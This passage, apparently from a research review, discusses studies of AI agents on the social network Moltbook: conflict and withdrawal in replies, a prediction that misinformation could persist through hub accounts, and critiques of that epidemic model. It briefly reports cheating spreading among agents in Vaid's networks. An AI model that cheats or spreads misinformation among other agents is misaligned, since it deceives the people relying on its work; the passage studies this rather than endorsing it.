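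*MoltNet* also found that hostile posts provoked more conflict in later replies, but that agents usually withdrew from arguments instead of escalating them. Withdrawal could help preserve a split, because opponents who stop talking can no longer persuade each other.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) warns that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach every agent through a few highly connected accounts. This prediction comes from a theory of epidemics on very large networks with stable hubs, but Moltbook's most connected accounts change rapidly, which weakens the prediction. The theory also assumes that something can spread through a single contact. This assumption fits the cheating in Vaid's networks, but an opinion that agents adopt only from a local majority could still die out.

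To test majority-vote models on Moltbook, researchers would have to follow the answers to one question over time and record what each agent had read before it replied.
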